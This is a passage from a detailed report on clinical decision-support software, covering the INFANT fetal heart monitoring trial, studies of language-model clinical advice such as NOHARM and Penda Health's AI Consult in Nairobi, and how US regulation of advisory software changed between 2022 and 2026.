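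Experience protects doctors only partly, as the mammogram experiment showed. In the study of 159,630 ECGs, physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the automated readings, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* finds that automation bias can be reduced but not reliably removed, and that heavy workloads and time pressure make it worse. Training in a quiet classroom may therefore have less effect on a busy ward.

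Teaching doctors when a particular program tends to fail seems more promising than general warnings. For atrial fibrillation, the lesson could use ECGs with early beats, muscle tremor and hidden P waves, and include some that the computer read correctly. To test the lesson, cardiologists could reread a random sample of ECGs from before and after it, without seeing the computer's answer. The hospital could then compare the share of wrong computer readings that ward doctors had corrected in each period.

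## Computer monitoring of the fetal heart during labour

The electrocardiogram experiments tested how doctors read a trace and which treatment they would choose, but not whether computer advice improved patients' health. Researchers have tested this in labour wards, in a trial of more than 46,000 women. They found no benefit for babies, although the software had matched experts in earlier tests.

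### What a cardiotocograph records

A cardiotocograph (CTG) is a continuous graph of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. An ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp picks up the heartbeat. Contractions briefly reduce the baby's oxygen supply. Most babies cope well, but a severe shortage can kill a baby or cause encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain that may lead to cerebral palsy.

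Midwives and doctors look at the baseline heart rate, how much it varies from moment to moment, and any temporary rises (accelerations) or falls (decelerations). They also check when falls occur, because one that starts late in a contraction is generally more worrying than one that starts and ends with the contraction.

Readers of a trace often disagree because they judge it by eye. On a noisy trace, one midwife may see a deceleration where another sees a gap in the signal. They may also be following different guidelines. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate* lists three, one international, one American and one British, and notes that experts disagree on how well such classifications predict acid in the baby's blood, a sign of oxygen shortage.

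Staff can also be slow to notice a problem. *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of 38 babies who were severely short of oxygen at birth. The trace was abnormal for 87% of them, compared with 29% of 120 other babies. Staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderate abnormality and 128 minutes to recognise a severe one. A computer seemed an obvious remedy because it could monitor every trace without the lapses caused by tiredness or distraction.

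### From trace to coloured alert

A research group in Plymouth, England, worked on such a program for many years, and a spin-off company, K2 Medical Systems, turned it into a product called INFANT. It runs on Guardian, a bedside computer system that displays the trace and stores the labour notes without interpreting them. INFANT first checks the quality of the signal. If the signal is good enough, it measures the baseline, variability, accelerations, decelerations and contractions. It then assesses the overall pattern and, if necessary, displays an alert, which is blue for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one.

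Suppose a baby's heart rate is steady at 140 beats per minute with normal variability, then starts to dip after each contraction. A program of this kind might give a blue alert at first, a yellow one if the dips became deeper and longer, and a red one if the variability also disappeared. INFANT does not recommend an action, so staff decide whether to turn the mother on her side, slow a drip that strengthens contractions, test the baby's blood or deliver the baby at once.

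*A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), the trial's protocol, summarises three early studies in which the Plymouth group ran the software outside live care. The software interpreted traces as well as expert obstetricians and better than routine practice. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it detected the need to intervene more than six hours before the staff acted and more than two hours before the experts detected it. It failed to predict one death, compared with several for the experts.

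These results were promising, but they came from the software's developers, and nobody had to act on its output. The six hours would have saved a baby only if staff had believed the alert and responded in time. The protocol describes the group's software as using the mother's clinical history and advising on how to manage the labour. The alerts in the trial did neither, so the early tests may have covered a more capable system than the trial did.

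### The INFANT trial

Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, set out three hypotheses:

- A substantial share of substandard care results from failing to identify abnormal heart-rate patterns.
- Better recognition of abnormal patterns would reduce substandard care and poor outcomes.
- Better recognition of normal patterns would reduce unnecessary intervention.

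Between January 2010 and August 2013, 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland enrolled 47,062 women who needed continuous monitoring. A computer assigned each woman at random to have INFANT's alerts displayed or not. Guardian displayed the trace in both groups. Staff knew which group each woman was in. They learned to use the software but received no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace.

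The researchers analysed 46,042 of the women. They counted an outcome as poor if the baby died during labour or within 28 days, needed cooling treatment for encephalopathy, or spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit after showing signs of harm at birth. They excluded deaths from congenital abnormalities.

| Result | Alerts displayed | No alerts displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 23,263 | 23,351 |
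| Poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |
| Deaths | 7 | 6 |
| Encephalopathy treated by cooling | 18 | 21 |
| Long stay in a neonatal unit | 147 | 144 |
| Births by caesarean section | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Births with forceps or suction | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| Women whose baby had a blood test during labour | 10.3% | 9.5% |

After adjustment, the risk of a poor outcome with alerts was 1.01 times the risk without them (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so the data are compatible with anything from an 18% reduction to a 25% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the risk, and the result rules out a reduction that large.

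The two groups did not differ at age two either. Parents of 6,707 children completed a questionnaire on development, and the average scores were 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without, on a scale that runs to 158. This evidence is weaker because many families did not reply and the sample excluded children who had already had a poor outcome.

The alerts led staff to take slightly more blood samples from the babies' scalps, a test that shows whether a worrying trace reflects a real lack of oxygen. Yellow alerts were also less frequent when staff could see them, at 0.35 an hour compared with 0.40 when the software recorded them unseen. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have corrected the cause, for example by slowing a drip, but had no direct evidence of this.

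The founder of K2 Medical Systems was one of the trial's investigators, and another investigator worked for the company. These ties make the result more credible, because it was not favourable to the company and any bias would probably have made it more so.

### False alarms and missed danger signs

Nearly all the women (97.5%) had a trace that triggered at least one alert, and about 11% had at least one red alert. Across the two groups, 4,748 women had a red alert and 343 babies had a poor outcome. As often happens with alarms for rare events, few of the women with a red alert, only about 7%, would have had a baby with a poor outcome even if a red alert had preceded every one.

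One of the investigators, Philip Steer, examined the last red alert before birth on 473 readable traces:

| Cause of the last red alert | Traces |
|---|---|
| Valid concern about the baby | 276 (58%) |
| Mother's heart rate | 128 (27%) |
| Acceleration that the program misclassified | 36 (8%) |
| Other | 33 (7%) |

The sensor sometimes picks up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's. Her pulse is usually slower, so the trace can look as if the baby's heart rate has suddenly dropped. The program may then apply its rules correctly to the mother's pulse, just as dose software may use another child's blood count. Steer was the only judge, and another expert might have classified some traces differently.

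The program also missed real danger signs. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, reviewed the 71 worst cases in the trial and judged the computer's interpretation completely valid in only 24. They gave it six or less out of ten in 28 cases, mostly because the program had missed decelerations (15 cases), reduced variability (seven) or contractions that came too often (five).

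These figures look much worse than those from the early tests. Selection may explain part of the gap, because a baby saved by a correct alert would not be among the 71. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since staff never saw the alerts for about half of these babies.

### From recognising a problem to preventing harm

A panel of senior clinicians reviewed the same 71 cases and judged that poor care was likely to have affected the outcome in 14 of the 35 with alerts and 13 of the 36 without, or 38% overall. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that most of this preventable harm seemed to come from poor decisions made after someone had recognised the abnormality. Steer and colleagues report substandard care of some kind in 45 of the 71 cases (63%) and found that the software had not reduced it.

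The finding about missed danger signs complicates this account. If the software often misread the traces of the babies who came to harm, the trial was a poor test of what accurate recognition could achieve. Still, an accurate alert would not have corrected a bad decision by staff who already knew the trace was abnormal.

INFANT could do little to improve those decisions because it assessed only the trace. It did not take into account how long the labour had lasted, how quickly it was progressing, whether the mother had a fever, or whether the baby was small. It also left out meconium, the baby's first faeces, which can be a sign of distress if it appears during labour. The same red alert could therefore appear for two women whom an experienced doctor would treat differently. One will probably give birth within ten minutes, so the midwife can help her deliver. The other is in early labour,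 has a fever and is expecting a small baby, and may need an urgent caesarean.

### Other explanations for the result

The same midwives and doctors cared for women in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at reading traces without them. That would have improved outcomes in the control group and hidden a benefit of the software. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to assign whole hospitals to use the software or not. They did not think this was feasible because too few hospitals had Guardian and poor outcomes were too rare.

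They had expected the alerts to help most where staff had little natural ability to recognise patterns, an ability that exposure to the software would not improve. The differences in blood sampling and yellow alerts also suggest that staff did not behave identically in the two groups. Learning may have hidden a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

Another possible explanation is the way the trial defined a poor outcome. The researchers had expected deaths, encephalopathy and long stays in a neonatal unit to contribute about a third each, but long stays made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes (85%). The overall result therefore mostly reflects these less severe cases. With only 13 deaths, the trial cannot rule out even a large effect on deaths.

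However, the more direct measures do not suggest a benefit. Severe acid build-up in umbilical cord blood, a sign that the baby has lacked oxygen, occurred in 148 babies with alerts and 131 without. Measurements were incomplete or missing for about 40% of babies, so this is useful supporting evidence rather than proof.

A more fundamental problem may be that the trace contains too little information about which babies are in danger. In the study of 38 severely affected babies, 29% of the comparison babies also had abnormal traces. *Smart Pregnancy* notes that after more than 50 years of cardiotocography, there is no definitive evidence that it reduces newborn deaths or long-term brain injury.

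The trace still has some value. Brocklehurst and colleagues cite combined results from older trials, in which continuous monitoring halved the risk of seizures in newborns compared with listening to the heart at intervals, but raised the odds of a caesarean by 63%. The trace is only weakly related to outcome, which probably limits what any software can achieve, however well it reads the trace. This weak relationship and the poor decisions after recognition seem to explain the result better than learning by the control group does.

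### Accuracy at one step

To prevent harm, several things have to go right in turn:

share of harm prevented = P(trace shows the danger in time) × P(recognised, given shown) × P(good response, given recognised) × P(harm avoided, given good response)

In an invented example, 100 babies will come to harm unless staff intervene. The trace shows the danger in time for 80 of them. Staff recognise the problem in 60% of these cases, or 48 babies, and respond well in half of those, or 24. A good response prevents harm half the time, so staff save 12 of the 100 babies.

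| Improvement | Babies saved |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Software raises recognition from 60% to 90% | 18 |
| Training raises good responses from 50% to 75% | 18 |
| Both | 27 |

The software in this example is excellent at its task, but the number of babies harmed falls only from 88 to 82, a reduction of about 7%. The INFANT trial could not have excluded such a small benefit. With poor outcomes in 0.7% of births, a trial would need more than a million births to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of this size.

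A safety case that cites agreement with experts therefore supports only the claim that the system recognises problems. The developer of an alert system also needs evidence that staff respond well and that their response helps. Collecting some of this evidence would cost much less than running a trial of 46,000 women. A hospital could run drills in which a simulated trace deteriorates, and record how long the team takes to call a doctor and decide on delivery. If teams already recognise the problem promptly but take 40 minutes to agree what to do, a more accurate alert will probably achieve little.

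The example also assumes that the software does not interfere with the other steps. A false red alert could take a doctor away from a baby in real danger, making a good response to that baby less likely. Measuring the software's accuracy on one trace at a time would not reveal this.

### Other trials and newer software

A smaller British trial gave a similar result. Brocklehurst and colleagues report that it tested decision support in 7,730 women whose babies had electrocardiogram monitoring through a scalp electrode, and found no reduction in acid build-up in the cord blood. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* appears to be the trial's protocol, and describes a program that gives staff real-time alerts. A Bulgarian trial suggested a benefit on the same measure, but it included only 220 women, so the larger trials deserve much more weight.

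NIHR, the British public body that funded the INFANT trial, suggested that maternity units look for other ways to improve recognition and decisions instead of investing in software that analyses only the heart rate. The national guideline on labour care at the time contained no recommendation about such systems.

Newer programs often use learned models, which recognise patterns better but are still limited by the trace. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* reports that these models typically have an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen affected baby than to a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. One model scored about 0.68 at detecting acidic cord blood, comparable to expert clinicians. The review attributes these modest scores partly to small datasets and noisy signals, and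 says that AI-based reading of the trace has not entered routine practice.

In *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Miyata, Shibata and colleagues (2025) compared AI with specialists at predicting oxygen shortage from traces. They state in their introduction that accurate analysis could potentially avoid over 70% of stillbirths, newborn deaths and brain injuries. The INFANT results make that figure hard to believe, because the panel found poor care likely to have affected the outcome in only 38% of the worst cases, and much of that care went wrong after the problem had been recognised.

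GE HealthCare has developed an algorithm that combines deep learning with written rules. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues trained it on clinician-labelled traces from 19 American birthing centres (*Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting fetal heart rate*, 2025). It marks features such as accelerations, decelerations and contractions to help clinicians interpret the trace.

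The company's researchers then tested whether the algorithm labels traces about as well as people do. *Non‐Inferiority Analysis of an FHR AI Algorithm to Clinician Interpretation* (Pardasani, Becker and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in February 2026, compared the two on recordings made at five American hospitals between 2013 and 2024. A panel of experts accepted or rejected each interpretation, and the study set a maximum threshold of 15% for the comparison. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026), a journal article published that August, compared the algorithm with registered nurses.

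The algorithm could not affect anyone's care because the recordings were old. Like the Plymouth group's early studies, the comparison measures how well software recognises features of a trace. To find out whether the algorithm helps babies, researchers would have to use it in live labours and count the outcomes, preferably in hospitals that have agreed what staff should do when it marks a dangerous pattern.

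## Language models that advise clinicians

A program that reads fetal heart traces produces a few kinds of output from one kind of data, whereas a large language model can comment on almost any case that a clinician describes in writing. Developers train the language model on a huge amount of text and, like other learned models, it has no list of rules for a specialist to check.

The model writes its answer one word at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a word's original probability is *p* and the temperature is *T*, its adjusted probability is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*).

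A low temperature makes a language model answer the same question consistently, but two descriptions of the same patient can still get opposite answers. Suppose a doctor asks whether to stop a drug, and the model gives "stop" a probability of 60% and "continue" 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, it will write "stop" about 98% of the time. If the doctor words the description slightly differently, the original probabilities might become 45% and 55%, and the model will then write "continue" about 88% of the time.

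In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how much changes to the details of a case affect language models' advice. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice and made ten altered versions of each. Specialists had confirmed that the alterations, such as an extra past illness, did not affect the right recommendation. Every model gave worse advice on the altered cases.

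### What retrieval adds

Some products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of guidelines and articles, then gives the model the passages it finds. This lets a hospital replace an old guideline without retraining the model, and lets a doctor open the source.

Wu and colleagues tested four clinical products of this kind. These had the lowest rates of severe errors, and the altered details affected them less than they affected general-purpose models. Retrieval may not be the only reason, because the products probably also contain carefully written instructions for handling medical questions.

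Retrieval can also go wrong. Suppose a British doctor wants to start metformin for a woman with an eGFR of 40. The British guideline mentioned at the beginning recommends a reduced dose for her. The table shows three ways retrieval could fail in this case.

| Failure | What the model receives | Possible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | Current American label | Do not start metformin |
| Outdated document | American label from before 2016 | Full dose, if her blood creatinine is within the old limit |
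| Right document, misread | Current British guideline | Full dose, because the model overlooks the reduction below 45 |

A doctor who opens the source may notice that it comes from the wrong country or is ten years old. If the model misreads the right source, the error is harder to catch because the doctor has to read the passage and compare it with the advice. Wu and colleagues did not assess the products' citations, and their results do not show how common each failure is.

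### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and often has no senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda came to use a language model. Penda began with decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. But the decision trees covered too few of the problems clinicians saw. In 2024, Penda added a button for requesting feedback from a language model, but clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits.

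The current version, AI Consult, runs automatically:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another field.
2. The record system sends the model what the clinician has written so far. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise relevant guidelines and give examples of good responses.
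3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician may then leave the plan unchanged.

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult gave a red response because the drug was unnecessary, and the clinician removed it.

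Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first called the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another early version, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the model reviewed the section they were still writing, which could trigger another red alert.

Penda set the thresholds for each colour by rewriting the instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red response. Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because clinicians were getting too many alerts. A specialist can read and correct these instructions, as they can a knowledge base, but cannot tell from them how the model will respond to a new patient.

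### Fewer errors on paper

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. For the other clinicians, the software recorded its responses without displaying them. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. AI Consult used GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis.

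The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the written records of a random sample of visits. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Korom and colleagues give the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one. The error rates follow from these:

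error rate without AI = (1 ÷ visits per error prevented) ÷ relative reduction

AI Consult prevented one treatment error per 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. This was a relative reduction of 12.7%, so the treatment error rate without AI Consult was about 57% (7.2% / 12.7%).

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
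| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 50% |

The reduction in testing errors could have been chance once the researchers allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics. The other three held up.

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians scored each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This makes the error rates uncertain, but it affects the comparison between groups less, because random disagreement tends to hide a real difference.

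A bigger problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes alone. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, and by the end of the study those who had it wrote about 600 characters per visit, while the others wrote 490. A clinician who had always asked about fever but rarely recorded the answer would appear to have improved just by writing it down. This probably exaggerates the benefit most for history-taking and less for treatment, where a change such as removing an unnecessary antibiotic affects what the patient receives.

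Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final response on treatment was red and in 34% where it was green, so a green tick was weak evidence that the treatment was right. For tests, the colour made no clear difference. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but it may also make them overconfident.

### Patients and safety reports

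Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of the patients seen with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those seen without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had this information for only about 39% of visits. Patients' reactions are also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted a prescription.

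Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. In six cases, AI Consult had produced a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. Three of these warnings were in shadow mode, so the clinicians could not see them. In the other three cases, clinicians either did not see the warnings or did not follow them.

Two patients in this group of six died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen whose clinician had AI Consult. The tool's red alerts were unreliable at that early stage, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

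In three more cases, AI Consult did not warn about the problem or suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. None of the 12 reports described harm caused by following its advice. But people report harm only if they notice it and connect it to the visit, so 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits cannot show that such harm never happened.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

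A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, focused on patient outcomes. They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

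The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
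| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for the clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted figure favours AI Consult although the raw percentages do not, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI Consult and 90 with it. The estimated effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

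Like the INFANT trial in labour wards, this trial could detect a halving of poor outcomes but not a modest improvement. Experts again rated the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the clinicians had AI Consult. AI Consult made no clear difference to the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or to the treatment of high blood pressure.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the alert was justified in only 284 cases.

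This review covered only alerts that had appeared. To estimate how often AI Consult misses a danger, experts would also have to review a random sample of green responses.

The experts did not attribute any death or hospital admission to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harm, and that detecting modest differences in such events might take more than 100,000 patients.

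Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinical officer says she would normally have sent home an infant with a heart murmur. She credits AI Consult with prompting a referral, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Missing the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days. Longer follow-up could show how often this happens, which a single case cannot.

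### Harmful advice and missing advice

Wu and colleagues designed their test, NOHARM, to count both harmful recommendations and omissions. For the 100 cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Wu and colleagues counted potential harm as severe only when all three raters did.

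One case concerns a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the drug again, more slowly and with preventive medicines. Graders marked this answer as the weaker one.

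The main analysis covered the four clinical products with retrieval and 20 language models, including general-purpose models and Google's MedGemma medical models. Depending on the system, following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The overall score gives weights of 1, 8 and 24 to mild, moderate and severe consequences. In an invented example, a patient needs an urgent referral (weight 24), a blood test (8) and advice on diet (1). A doctor checking each sentence of an answer with only the blood test and dietary advice would find no mistake. The answer covers two of the three actions, but only 9 ÷ 33, or 27%, of the total weight.

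These percentages do not predict how many real patients would be harmed. Another language model graded the answers. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway.

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better with access to AI, but still scored lower than many of the models did alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all its suggestions would have given them a higher score than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's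 answers, evidently because theplans and the answers left out different things.

A model is less useful as a second opinion if it repeats the clinician's mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models for this problem. When the question included a clinician's misleading reasoning, the models gave less accurate diagnoses and repeated some of the harmful next steps the clinician had suggested. AI Consult may have the same weakness, because its only information about the patient comes from the clinician's notes.

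Keeping only the steps that a model consistently recommended reduced this problem. For 10 of the 21 models, it would have eliminated all repeated suggestions that could lead to death, the most dangerous category. To see why this works and where it fails, suppose a system asks the model five times and keeps whatever appears in at least three answers.

| Chance that a step appears in one answer | Chance that it survives the vote |
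|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 80% | 94% |

The vote removes most occasional mistakes but keeps nearly all of those the model makes consistently. It can also discard a good suggestion that appears in only two of five answers, which matters when most severe errors are omissions. Using a different company's model as a reviewer may help more with consistent mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that this worked better on average than having a model review its own answer.

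### Deliberately wrong advice

An experiment in Pakistan tested what doctors do when a language model misleads them. It ran from June to August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians took part after completing a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received correct suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions, but only for some of the cases, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*.

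About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. Those who received the flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Training did not fully protect them, much as experience only partly protected doctors from wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms.

The experiment does not show how much worse the wrong advice was than no advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. Suppose physicians score 70 unaided, 80 with correct advice and 65 with wrong advice. The two groups would differ by 15 points, but the wrong advice would have lowered scores by only five. The other ten points would come from the correct advice raising the comparison group's scores. A third group with no access to the model would have separated the two effects.

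These physicians also chose when to consult the model, whereas AI Consult responds without being asked, after the clinician has written down a plan. Clinicians can compare the advice with their plan, which may protect them from wrong advice, but only an experiment at Penda that included wrong responses could confirm this.

### Evidence for one version in one workflow

Testers can check all 72 situations in the simplified leukaemia rules described earlier. But thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient produce more than a billion combinations, and clinicians can describe each combination in many ways. Any test of a language model therefore covers only a small sample of the questions it will receive.

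Before introducing the current AI Consult, Penda reviewed 100 random cases from the earlier version. One had too little information to analyse, and none of the other 99 responses was unsafe. This result shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe advice was below about 3%. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so if each visit produced one response, a 3% rate would mean over 30 unsafe responses daily. A random sample also consists mostly of common complaints and may contain no rare emergencies.

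An update can make the model better on average while introducing new mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 1,000 test cases wrong. The new version corrects 30 of these but makes mistakes on 20 cases that the old version got right. The total falls from 40 to 30, but 20 of those 30 mistakes are new. Clinicians who have learned where the old version fails will not expect the new mistakes.

AI Consult can work with any suitable language model, so Penda can easily replace GPT-4o. A newer model may well give better advice, but the studies of AI Consult would not prove it. Agweyu and colleagues similarly describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

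Penda's shadow mode is a practical way to check an update. The new version could run unseen on real visits while clinicians continue to use the old one. Physicians would then review the cases where the two versions disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree, to find mistakes that both make. This would test the new version on the clinicians' own abbreviations and spelling, which a prepared set of cases might not include. It would not show how clinicians respond to the new advice.

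Results also depend on how people use the tool. In the first month of the earlier study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. In the following weeks, it reduced them by 12.7%. The tool ran on GPT-4o in both periods, but in between, Penda made the software faster and more reliable, and managers started coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The randomised trial introduced no incentives of this kind, which may be one reason for its weaker result. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching could not assume a 12.7% reduction.

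### Compared with unaided care

The strongest argument for using AI Consult is that clinical officers make many mistakes without it. If physicians found treatment errors in over half of unaided visits, waiting for a nearly perfect tool would let such errors continue. Wu and colleagues make the same argument about specialist advice, which many patients wait a long time to receive. In their test, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any model's advice.

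It is fairer to compare the tool with the best care a clinic could otherwise provide than with doing nothing, because a doctor waiting for a specialist would usually do something. At Penda, that care might include more of the decision trees that had already improved adherence to guidelines, and whose rules a specialist can check. The tool may also take time away from other patients. In the first study, the median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, although in the trial it was 11 minutes in both groups.

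The benefit also depends on how many errors clinicians make unaided. In a hypothetical example, a tool prevents 20% of those errors but introduces a new error in 1% of visits.

| Per 1,000 visits | Clinic with many errors | Clinic with few errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the tool | 300 | 40 |
| Errors prevented | 60 | 8 |
| New errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors with the tool | 250 | 42 |

The same tool helps one clinic and slightly harms the other. Errors also differ in severity, so even a clinic that makes many errors could be worse off overall if the errors the tool introduced were much more dangerous than those it prevented.

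Continuing to use AI Consult seems reasonable for Penda. The trial found no sign of harm and perhaps a small benefit, and the model cost about four US cents per patient. Average spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, which more than covered the cost of the model, though not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the system. Penda would need to keep checking green responses as well as red ones. A hospital whose doctors make few mistakes and can easily ask a specialist would need much stronger evidence that the tool rarely introduces errors.

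## What regulators and standards require of software that only advises

How much evidence a developer must produce before selling advisory software depends largely on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In the United States, some of it is not a device at all. In 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress changed the definition to exclude software that meets all four of these criteria:

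- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system such as an electrocardiogram machine.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or general, such as a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
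- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The independent review criterion matters most for safety because it makes the doctor responsible for catching the software's mistakes. Advice for patients cannot qualify because no professional reviews it.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA interprets the criteria in guidance, which is not legally binding. Some developers disliked the 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the law. The FDA replaced it with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued that on 29 January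 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the versions.

| Feature of the software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation instead of a list | Device | Device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Calculates a patient's risk of a disease | Device | The FDA will leave some risk scores alone |
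| Explains how it reaches its advice | Detailed explanation expected | A summary that suits the user and avoids information overload |

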